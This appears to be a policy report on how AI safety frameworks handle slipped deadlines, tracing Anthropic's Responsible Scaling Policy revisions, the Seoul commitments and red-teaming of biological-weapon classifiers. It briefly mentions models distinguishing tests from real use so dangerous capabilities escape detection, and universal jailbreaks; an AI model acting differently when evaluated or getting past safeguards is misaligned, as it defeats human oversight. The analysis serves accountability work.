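# When AI safety deadlines slip: revising dates, targets and safeguards in staged governance

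## What can slip, and what a regime can do about it

Staged governance permits a risky activity in steps instead of all at once. The people in charge set a condition for each step, such as a date, a test or a working safeguard, and the activity moves on when it meets that condition. A set of such rules or promises is a staged regime, and the condition that marks the end of a step is a milestone. Governments use this approach for vaccination programmes, clean-air laws and weapons purchases. Since 2023, several developers of the most capable AI models have promised to use it for parts of their own work.

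House building is a familiar example of staged checks. An inspector checks the foundations before the walls go up, somebody checks the wiring before plaster covers it, and the family moves in after a final inspection. If the foundations are due to pass on 1 June but the concrete is still too weak that day, the project has a slip, which is a milestone not met when it was due. The original plan, with its date and required concrete strength, is the baseline for measuring the slip. If nobody keeps that plan on file, a rewritten one will show no slip.

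Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, train a model, test it, use it internally and then release it, perhaps to a few customers first and then to everyone. Before release, a developer might test whether the model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer holds the model back until protections against that use are in place. The release decision then depends on the state of both the model and its safeguards, and either can differ from what was planned.

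### Frameworks, thresholds and if-then commitments

Developers mostly write the rules for these steps themselves. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will judge and limit severe risks from its most capable models. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote with guidance from over 100 experts, traces the practice from 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers promised to publish frameworks, and twelve companies published or updated frameworks in 2025. Most cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber capabilities, and highly autonomous models. Outsiders can check little of this. Bengio and colleagues found few external assessments of compliance and no standardised audits, and the frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical risk limits used in aviation and nuclear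 power.

A capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compared, OpenAI has two. At "High", a model could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and OpenAI requires safeguards and security controls. At "Critical", a model could open unprecedented new pathways, and OpenAI halts further development until its protections meet a stricter standard. xAI uses scores on public benchmarks, while most of the others describe the level in words, and it is hard to test whether a model has reached it. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by one of the people who helped to develop the idea, gives an example of such a threshold. A model reaches it if it could advise a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, well enough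 to give that person something like a 10 percent chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The ideal test would be to see whether novices could succeed with the model's help, but nobody can run it. Developers mostly set the model easier tasks, such as questions about biology. A model that does badly on those is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be near it. Some frameworks therefore include a buffer, so that the stronger safeguards apply once tests put a model close to the threshold.

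An if-then commitment is a promise to apply a safeguard if a threshold is crossed. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a developer promising to add stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy such weapons. The Carnegie Endowment primer adds that the developer will delay deployment or development if the protections would not otherwise be ready. Part of the appeal is that people who disagree about when dangerous models will arrive can sign the same promise, because it requires protections as soon as such models arrive and little more than testing if they never do. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced they could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. By the developers' own account, there was no slip in these cases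 because the safeguards were available when they were needed.

### Three kinds of slip

Sometimes a rule or standard is not ready when the work it governs is, so nobody can judge whether the work complies. The European Union postponed duties under its AI Act because standards were late. Company frameworks can have the same gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind's early framework left it to a later version to match protections to capability levels, and the Anthropic policy in the comparison by Bengio and colleagues had not yet defined its fourth safety level or any above it. A missing rule counts as a slip only if someone had promised it by a certain point. In 2024 the primer sketched a possible timetable, with more emphasis on formal standards and outside audits starting in one to two years, but that sets no baseline because nobody committed to it.

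A developer can also promise to meet an existing standard by a certain date and not have a working safeguard by then. The reason may be lack of effort or money, but in AI it can also be that nobody knows how to build the safeguard. When the Carnegie Endowment published its primer, getting models to refuse harmful requests reliably without refusing almost everything was an open problem, and the primer offered no guarantee of a solution within any particular timeframe. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that attacks on safeguards were succeeding less often than before, but still at a relatively high rate. A date for solving a research problem is less certain than a date for installing known equipment, so missing it is weaker evidence of bad faith.

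The last case is a model that reaches a capability threshold before the safeguard exists. This can happen even when every rule is written and every team is on schedule, for example if the safeguard is due in December and the model reaches the threshold in September. Google DeepMind's framework provided for this explicitly: "A model may reach evaluation thresholds before mitigations at appropriate levels are ready." This is also the easiest slip to overlook because, unlike a missed date, it is visible only to someone who runs the right test and gets an accurate result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected before release.

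One slip can cause another. If a standard is late, engineers do not know what to build, so the safeguard is late too, and a new model can cross the threshold in the meantime. It still helps to separate these cases because different parties are at fault. A regulator or standards body is responsible for a late rule, and a developer is responsible for a late safeguard. If a model crosses a threshold earlier than expected, the only party at fault may be whoever forecast the pace of progress.

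### Four responses

In the weak concrete example, the inspector could set a new date of 1 August for concrete of the same strength (an extension), accept the weaker concrete (a lowered target), require weekly visits and a second engineer's signature because the builder missed the date (tightening), or forbid any work on the walls until the foundations pass (a hold).

Most real decisions combine these. An extension with a hold is ordinary prudence. The builder gets two more months and puts nothing on top of the foundations until then. An extension without a hold is much riskier, because the walls go up before the concrete is proved, yet the two sound almost the same when announced. A lowered target often comes with a later date, so it can pass for a mere extension. It also removes the case for a hold, since nobody has missed anything under the new terms. A developer can lower the target by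 changing its promise, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Google DeepMind's rule for the early threshold, as the Carnegie Endowment primer quotes it, let the company choose between a hold and a tightening when the time came. It would either put further deployment or development on hold or add protocols, such as more precise early-warning tests. Holds also differ in scope. In Meta's framework, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, a "High" rating blocks release and a "Critical" rating stops development. A developer can hold back general release and still offer the model to a small group of users.

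The responses also differ in who bears the burden of a missed deadline. An extension without a hold leaves the people exposed to the risk without the protection for longer, and a lowered target may leave them without it for good. Holds and tightening place the burden on the party doing the activity. That seems right when that party is the one running late, since it then has a reason to hurry. It seems less fair when the regulator is late with the standard and the developer has to wait, which is probably the best argument for an extension in such cases.

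### Delay when the hazard grows

In many programmes, the hazard stays roughly constant while the work runs late. A town that finishes its flood wall six months late faces much the same flood risk throughout the delay. Epidemics are an exception, since infections can multiply within weeks. Frontier AI is another, because the models that a safeguard has to contain change during the delay.

The usual measure of that change is task length, or "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes at a given success rate, commonly 50 or 80 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, put the doubling time at roughly four months, compared with seven months on an earlier trend. Anthropic's own models went from tasks of about an hour and a half in early 2025 to 12-hour tasks a year later, or three doublings in twelve months. In May 2026,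 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, reported a similar rate in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, with the length of cyber tasks doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024.

If task length doubles every $D$ months and a safeguard arrives $L$ months late, the models it meets can handle tasks longer than those it was planned for by a factor of

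$$2^{L/D}$$

With a four-month doubling time and a six-month delay, the factor is $2^{6/4} = 2^{1.5}$, or about 2.8. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the other estimates show.

| Doubling time | 3 months late | 6 months late | 12 months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8.0 times |
| 4.7 months | 1.6 times | 2.4 times | 5.9 times |
| 7 months | 1.3 times | 1.8 times | 3.3 times |
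| 8 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |

The calculation makes the generous assumption that the planners correctly predicted growth up to the due date. In November 2025 AISI estimated the doubling time at eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. If the February figure held, a developer who had used the November figure to plan a safeguard a year ahead, and delivered it on time, would face models with about twice the expected task length, and those models could have crossed a threshold before the safeguard was due.

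The trend in these numbers is more reliable than any single estimate. METR, a nonprofit that created the best-known version of the measure, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One of the measure's main authors, writing for METR (2026), said he did not know whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. He still stood by the long-run trend, because errors of that size matter less when horizons have grown by several orders of magnitude. AISI's cyber estimate also has weaknesses. Only six of the tasks take experts eight hours or more, and for most tasks AISI relied on experts' guesses at the time needed. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when its researchers left out any one model. But two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, came in well above the trend, and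 AISI could not tell whether they marked a new trend.

By then the tests were nearing the limit of what they could measure. METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the existing tasks. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an account in MIT Technology Review, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

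That gap between checkable tasks and messy ones is the main reason to think the 2.8 may be too high. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compared the forecasts with data OpenAI and Google had released about their internal AI use. He found far shorter task lengths in real work and, at OpenAI between June and October 2026, much slower growth than the METR trend would predict. But METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported. At double the pace, as much progress happens during a six-month delay as formerly happened in a year. Outsiders cannot check METR's finding properly because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence,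 as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) stressed. A factor between 1.7 and 3 for six months seems fair for well-specified software and cyber tasks, but the factor for messier tasks is unknown.

Task length measures how hard a task a model can do in the domains tested, not how dangerous the model is, so a factor of 2.8 does not mean 2.8 times the risk. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A model with a long horizon in programming may be no help to someone planning a poisoning, while a short answer to a dangerous question could do great harm. AISI likewise cautioned that its results do not show how the models would perform against defended, real-world systems. The figure does show that a late safeguard will probably be used on models its designers did not have in mind, and that somebody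 should test it again before relying on it.

Extending a deadline can have the same effect as lowering the target, because the models become more capable while the wording of the requirement stays the same. The strength of this effect depends on the safeguard. A human reviewer who checks each finished piece of work has more to check and may miss more as the pieces get longer, whereas a rule that keeps a model off the internet may work about as well as before. Where the effect is strong, keeping the original level of protection requires pairing the new date with a tightening or a hold.

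A hold that covers only release leaves a gap, because training can continue. AISI tested a later version of Mythos Preview, under the same name, and it completed a simulated cyberattack that no model had completed before. One developer's hold also doesn't bind its rivals. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggested that early voluntary promises could include an escape clause for that situation, a rule written in advance for when a developer may set the promise aside. The primer's suggested trigger was a competitor outside the commitments coming close to building more capable models.

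## Safeguards tied to capability thresholds: the promise to pause

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, promised to stop scaling up its models whenever its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic was the first developer to publish such a safety framework, and eleven others have followed. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the promise with a narrower one. The company keeps the old versions online, so anyone can compare the wording.

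### The rule of 2023

Anthropic (2023) based version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed Claude 2, its best model at the time, at ASL-2, the level for models that showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable to add much risk. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and survive without human help. Anthropic had not yet defined ASL-4.

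Each level came with two sets of safeguards. Containment measures mostly protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Anthropic promised to have these measures in place before it trained an ASL-3 model. Deployment measures had to be ready before anyone inside or outside the company used the model. The hardest deployment measure to meet was a test in which world-class experts would have to try, and fail, to get the model to help them cause a catastrophe.

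The policy included a buffer. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and to set the tests to trigger at about one-sixth of the level of real concern. If a model would become dangerous at 600 units, for example, the tests would trigger at 100. A model tested at 99 units would not trigger them and could grow to 396 before the next test, which is still short of 600. Anthropic also planned to test every three months, to catch improvements that need no new training run.

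If a test triggered and the next level's containment measures were ready, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they were not ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test proved overcautious, the company would write a better one and amend the policy before resuming training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and built its containment measures. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would decide whether to delete them. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

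Version 1.0 had a narrow escape clause. Anthropic could imagine loosening the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it was about to cause a global catastrophe. The company would do so only in consultation with governments and would make its case in public as far as possible. Ordinary competition was not grounds for loosening them. When judging how much danger a model added, Anthropic would exclude other companies' language models from the comparison, because a rival's dangerous model did not make the same danger acceptable in Anthropic's.

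Anthropic also described the promise this way in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's interest in such policies. It said it was "unilaterally adopting" its protocols and that the commitment to pause was perhaps their most notable aspect.

### Smaller changes, 2024 to May 2025

In the first recorded slip, Anthropic finished its latest round of tests three days late. It reported the delay on its public page of policy updates when it looked back after a year. It also admitted that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that in one domain it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. Version 2.0, which took effect in October 2024, doubled the testing interval to six months and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic said that the shorter interval led to rushed work and that nobody could yet measure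 the margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and the company disclosed the lapses itself. But it changed the rules it had just failed to meet so that the same performance would pass next time, and it alone judged whether the lapses mattered.

The same version also changed a threshold. Under version 1.0, a model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could complete, at least once in ten tries, at least half of a set of autonomous tasks that would each take an expert two to eight hours. Version 2.0 made that level a "checkpoint" that called for more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said it no longer believed such abilities warranted ASL-3. Judging by the task lengths in the previous section, Claude models probably reached roughly this level during 2025, so the change mattered in practice.

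In version 1.0, Anthropic had also promised to define each safety level before it first trained a model at the level below. For example, it would define ASL-4, along with tests for its warning signs, before training an ASL-3 model. The company dropped this promise in version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, less than two months before it first activated ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic explains in the changelog attached to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels, so the old promise added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds each time it upgraded its safeguards. Its public update page mentions the new promise but not the one it replaced.

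In substance, Anthropic kept part of the old promise. Version 2.1 described two capabilities beyond those that ASL-3 was meant to handle, but not the safeguards they would require. The capabilities were substantial help to a state's weapons programme and a dramatic acceleration of AI research. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), issued that May, still left the content of the ASL-4 standards to "a future update". The company did undertake to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or deploying a model that reached it. Because that description could come just before training or deployment, the new promise gives up the main benefit of the original, which was time to build a safeguard after specifying it.

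Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, when all of Anthropic's models were still at ASL-2. The company activated ASL-3 for the first time later that month. The new version narrowed the range of attackers that the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Previously, the standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", roughly meaning employees controlled by a capable foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all sophisticated insiders, and it defined a sophisticated insider as anyone who had standing access to systems that process model weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore did not cover the people best placed to steal a model. Version 1.0 had also been stricter about outsiders, requiring that even states could not steal the weights without significant expense. By version 2.2, the standard excluded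 state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic.

Anthropic called the insider change a minor revision to a footnote. It argued that the danger from a model at this level comes from large numbers of people using it without safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the model's protections on almost any request) than through theft, and that the few employees able to steal the weights did not add much to the risk. Anthropic may well be right about the likelihoods, though it gave no figures for either route. But theft can be worse, because a company can patch a jailbreak but cannot recall stolen weights that somebody has posted online. Anthropic concedes in the same policy that safeguards are probably easy to strip from a model once its weights are out.

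In this report's terms, the May change was a lowered target, made days before the requirement would first apply. In return, Anthropic offered only a general commitment to keep improving insider protections as it prepared for higher levels. It justified the change entirely by the nature of the threat and did not say whether it could have met the older wording, which is what an outsider would most want to know.

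### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The board approves such changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that has a say in choosing directors. Version 3.0 (2026) divides safeguards into those Anthropic will adopt regardless of what others do and those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

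Anthropic has dropped its general pause rule and now commits to delaying development in two situations. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress. In the first, Anthropic has such a model or is about to have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can already make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

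Neither description covers a close race with one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gives as its reason for the rewrite. The rewrite also reverses the effect of uncertainty. Under version 2.2, the company had to treat a model as above a threshold unless it could show that the model was safely below it. Under version 3.0, the commitment to delay applies only if the company has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it concedes that it will often lack the information.

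The pause also shortens the lead it depends on. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead and regards a lead of under three months as too small to count. If its rivals keep working while it pauses, the commitment lapses after about six months, whether or not the safeguard is finished.

The new policy moved high-end security to the list of recommendations for the industry. Under the old policy, a model able to accelerate AI research dramatically required at least the ASL-4 security standard, meant to stop states from stealing the weights. The new policy recommends protection "roughly in line with RAND SL4", a comparable level on a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, but Anthropic does not promise to reach it. Its own promises at that threshold include ambitious security research, logging and AI-assisted review of all critical development work, and systematic tests of the model's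 behaviour. Anthropic also promised to keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones.

Another threshold in the old policy required Anthropic to make a written case that misalignment risks were under control once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach this level, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold, and with it the requirement to make such a case. Anthropic had meanwhile published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which covers some of the same ground.

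Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange for weakening its promise to pause. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months on all its public models and its riskier internal ones. Each report must cover the evidence, the safeguards, the remaining risk and why the company thinks the benefits justify it. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets public but non-binding goals. If the decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models are already dangerous, the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. In that case, the company must also explain how it compares with its competitors and what it has done to press for regulation.

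Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic's leaders or the Trust judge that the public version omits something important. The reviewer sees a nearly complete text, must not have a financial interest in the company, and publishes its findings. But Anthropic sends out the report within a week of giving it to the board and asks for comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, have already approved it. Anthropic hopes to move the review earlier. For now, the review cannot stop a release, though it can embarrass the company afterwards.

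Four revisions followed between April and July 2026, and some of them strengthened the checks. Version 3.1 made clear that Anthropic could still pause in situations the policy does not cover. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and veto the choice of reviewer. But Version 3.4 narrowed internal access to the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to a group of at least 200 employees.

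### The case for the change, and the replies

Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment primer on if-then commitments, led the work on version 3.0. He and Anthropic give overlapping reasons for the change, mainly that a pause by one careful developer may make the world less safe. If the others keep going, the least careful set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic acknowledges that this "has not yet arisen". That counts partly in its favour, since it changed the rule before having to make any major sacrifice to comply. But it also means the argument rests on a forecast of how rivals and governments would respond to a pause. Williams and Freund raise the opposite possibility, that a real pause would have been a believable warning and might have pushed others to act. They doubt that a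 Risk Report admitting to unacceptable danger would have the same effect.

Karnofsky also argues that the old rules distorted the work they were meant to guide, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous burdens or a halt, which gave the company a reason not to declare it. Anthropic (2026) adds that it could have avoided the problem by making ASL-4 and ASL-5 easy to meet, but this would have defeated their purpose. Anthropic also found the evidence about the thresholds less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but longer laboratory studies were inconclusive and took so long that better models had been released before they ended.

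The point about incentives is a good one, but it applies to any threshold with consequences, including the one in version 3.0. Whether a model is "highly capable" decides whether outside review can become compulsory and whether the promise to delay applies, and Anthropic has already redefined the term twice. Under version 3.4, the threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the overall rate of progress doubles in a way that plausibly comes from automated research and seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If AI tools greatly sped up research but other factors offset the gain, the threshold would not be met. Anthropic says it wants to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, which has proved hard to define. METR now puts the company's pace on well-defined tasks at about twice what it was. That figure covers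 a narrower set of abilities than the policy does, so it does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold, but it is close enough that small changes in the definition could decide the answer.

Anthropic's evidence does not show that it could not have met the requirement it had written into its old policy. To argue that the higher requirements were out of reach for one company, it cites RAND's judgment that the SL5 standard is "currently not possible", but the standard that moved to the industry list is SL4, one grade lower. SL5 is still relevant, because the old policy allowed that something stricter than ASL-4 might prove necessary.

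Karnofsky's last argument is that early frameworks were always going to change. He saw the original as a first version of a completely new kind of risk management, and he expected revisions as drastic as those in other large projects he had worked on. Anthropic had always said in the policy that it would make updates, but in version 1.0 it wrote, "We expect most updates to this process to be incremental", and gave new safety levels and small changes to tests as examples. Someone who read that in 2023 had little reason to think the pause itself was provisional.

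Some people say they relied on the commitment to pause. Critics of the rewrite say Anthropic employees repeatedly told them that the policy bound the company, and some say that people made career decisions on that basis. Karnofsky thinks there is probably some truth in this but says he has seen few specifics about who promised what and who acted on it. Williams and Freund report that he calls the old commitment "implied", but the documents support the critics on this point. Anthropic wrote in bold type in 2023 that it was committing to pause, and it advertised this to the British government.

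A related complaint is that Anthropic could drop its commitment too easily. The emergency clause in version 1.0 required it to consult governments and make a public case. Version 2 had a broader clause, which Williams and Freund quote. If another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, and it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to act. In February 2026 Anthropic amended the policy instead of using either clause, which required only the board's approval, consultation with the Trust and a published explanation. If a developer can amend a promise this easily, the promise is about as reliable as the developer's reluctance to look bad. Anthropic did accept other obligations, including Risk Reports, but it chose them itself, at the same time as it chose to drop the commitment.

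Williams and Freund first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then warmed to it. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the escape clause, or drop it openly and offer something else. They prefer the last, and they value the Risk Reports because no other frontier company explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They still worry that Anthropic assesses its own work, that it has not pushed for regulation as hard as its own reasoning implies it should, and that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the added openness. They also admit that losing the pause bothered them less than it bothered others, partly because they had never thought Anthropic likely to go through with it. That is a fair reason for their calm but a weak defence of the original promise, which had presumably earned the company some trust from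 people who did expect it to pause.

### What other developers' promises depend on

Before Anthropic's rewrite, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tied their safeguards to competitors' behaviour. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has produced a model at OpenAI's "High" or "Critical" level without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

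Google DeepMind kept far more discretion. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them. It named no triggering event, did not commit to announcing a decision, and set no minimum level of protection.

OpenAI's clause comes closest to requiring something of the company in return for using the exit, while Google DeepMind's is barely a commitment. But OpenAI's has an obvious weakness, because it is easy to have stronger safeguards than a competitor that has almost none. Anthropic's version 3.0 avoids that problem for existing protections, which it promises to keep whatever others do. For future ones, it reverses the usual order by starting with the weaker requirement and committing to more only if there is evidence about its rivals.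 OpenAI starts with the stronger requirement and needs a reason to lower it.

The retreat had spread by July 2026, when the Future of Life Institute found in its AI Safety Index that four companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The institute is not a neutral observer, because it campaigns on the dangers of AI and in 2023 organised an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. For the index's 2025 editions, its staff gathered company documents and answers to a voluntary questionnaire, which a panel of outside experts used to grade each company. That method works reasonably well for spotting changes in published wording, but it is much less able to show whether a company would have kept to the older wording or whether its safeguards got any worse. The figure of four also combines pledges that were deleted with pledges that were only made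 conditional, although a developer can still be caught breaking a conditional pledge.

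## Safety promises with a calendar date

A safety promise tied to a capability threshold comes due when a test, usually run by the developer, shows that a model has crossed the threshold. If the promise has a set date instead, it comes due regardless of what the models can do, and anyone can tell when the date has passed. It is harder to tell whether the developer did what it promised, especially when the wording was vague or the developer assesses its own work.

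### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung, IBM, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The company had to explain in its framework at what point a severe risk would become intolerable and how it would keep the risk from its models below that point. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not do so.

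Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks when they signed, so they had little left to do by the deadline. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published theirs that February, just in time. METR's 2025 collection of such policies had none from six of the sixteen companies: IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' promises, found that ten of the sixteen did not fully comply. Its count is higher, presumably because a company could publish on time but leave out part of what it had promised.

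Elon Musk's xAI gave itself an extension and then missed the new date. On the day the summit opened, it published a draft that applied only to future models not yet in development, and it promised a revised version within three months. That deadline passed in May without one. In July, xAI released a new flagship model, Grok 4, without waiting for the final version, which came out in August 2025.

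The agreement was voluntary. It had no penalty for companies that missed the date, no procedure for requesting more time, and no one to decide who had complied. The Midas Project's count is the closest thing to an official judgment, but the group has no formal role in the agreement. The date probably still did some good, because so many frameworks probably would not have appeared within the same few days without the Paris summit. But it seems to have worked best on companies that expected to face questions there.

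### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

Anthropic created its Frontier Safety Roadmap with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, when it narrowed its promise to pause. It set the first goals on 19 February 2026, with the earliest due on 1 April. The company publicly logs each change on the roadmap page and keeps the old wording and target dates in an archive, Anthropic's *Previous goals*. For most goals, it also includes how confident it was at the start. The log had twelve entries by 19 October.

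Anthropic also says that its goals can change as it learns more, but that it will try not to make them less ambitious because it "simply can't execute". This standard is useful but hard to apply, because every organisation has too few people for everything it wants to do and can describe almost any unfinished job as a lower priority. To tell a failure to execute from a real change in priorities, an outsider would want to know how far the work had got when the plan changed and what the company gained by doing something else.

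#### The security study

One February goal was to choose and begin one to three ambitious security projects, which Anthropic calls "moonshots", by 1 April. On 2 April Anthropic logged this as done, with two projects. In one, it would mock up how its main work would run under extreme security, with isolated networks, a few restricted remote connections and matching physical controls. In Phase 1 of that project, due by 15 May, staff would only draw up an inventory of the components needed and a preliminary analysis of costs and timelines.

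On 5 May, ten days before Phase 1 was due, Anthropic moved the deadline to 30 September. It judged that putting the people and resources into a broad programme of more ordinary security improvements, called "Leveling up across the board", would do more for safety. It had also come to doubt that isolated networks were feasible within the next one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It kept the study partly to get a firmer view of whether they were.

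This was an extension, since the content of Phase 1 stayed the same. It fits Anthropic's standard reasonably well, because the company announced the change before the deadline and named the work that would benefit. The new date also stayed within the six months the company had originally allowed each project to answer its main questions.

Phase 1 was only an inventory and a rough estimate, and with ten days left most of it should have been finished. The extension of four and a half months suggests that the work was well behind or had barely begun, but Anthropic did not say which. Outsiders will have trouble finding out whether moving the resources was a good decision, because the programme that gained them runs until July 2027 and aims at "a strong majority" of a list of improvements, and the company redacts some security details from the public roadmap.

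Anthropic lists the work as completed on 30 September. It had built prototype environments, run workloads in them to see how much the restrictions would reduce productivity, drawn up the inventory, and begun adding some of the controls to its real systems. But it said it had not focused on the physical security controls, "in favor of other work". Its descriptions of the mock-up in February, April and May had included those controls.

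Whether Anthropic missed the goal depends on which sentence of it one reads. Read strictly, Phase 1 required only the inventory and the analysis, and Anthropic seems to have done more than that. But the mock-up as a whole was supposed to include physical controls, and it did not. Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components", which is a fair description, but using the word "completed" on that basis is generous. On the same day, it added physical security goals for its data centres to the programme due in July 2027. It gave its growing number of data centres as the reason and did not present the new goals as a replacement for the missing work, although the two may partly overlap.

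The study also seems to have been more useful than Anthropic expected when it postponed the work. By October, the company planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". This plan falls well short of isolating all its research, but it is a big change from the company's doubts in May.

The other project kept its original date of 30 September. Anthropic wanted a prototype that could sign a model's outputs to tie them to a particular set of weights. If an intruder secretly altered the model, the signatures would no longer match. The company built a prototype that runs on its production systems and extended signing to all its internal model traffic, where it caught one rare and harmless fault. In the log entry that declared the goal met, Anthropic also changed the name from "provable inference" to "inference verification", because there are several ways to get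 high assurance and the old name suggested only one. The looser name does not appear to hide a weaker result, since the prototype still does the specific job described in April, but Anthropic has not put evidence in the log that would let others confirm this.

#### The red-teaming goal

Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses. Anthropic runs a bug bounty that pays outsiders to do this. Hundreds of people look for ways past its classifiers, the programs that screen conversations for help with chemical and biological weapons. In February, Anthropic set itself a target date of 1 January 2027 for building an internal method at least as good as all of those people together. It would test this with a report on whether the internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than the bounty's. Anthropic had moderate confidence in meeting the date because this was a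 research problem.

The company finished the work on 6 October, almost three months early. It compared an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September 2026, using the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers, for a total of 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

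This is the best entry in the log. Anthropic set the test eight months before it had the result, could have failed it, and reported numbers that others can challenge. But eight questions is a small set, and Anthropic both chose and judged the comparison. The February goal also covered chemical weapons, but the comparison used only classifiers for biological weapons. Anthropic has promised a longer account, which may address some of these limitations.

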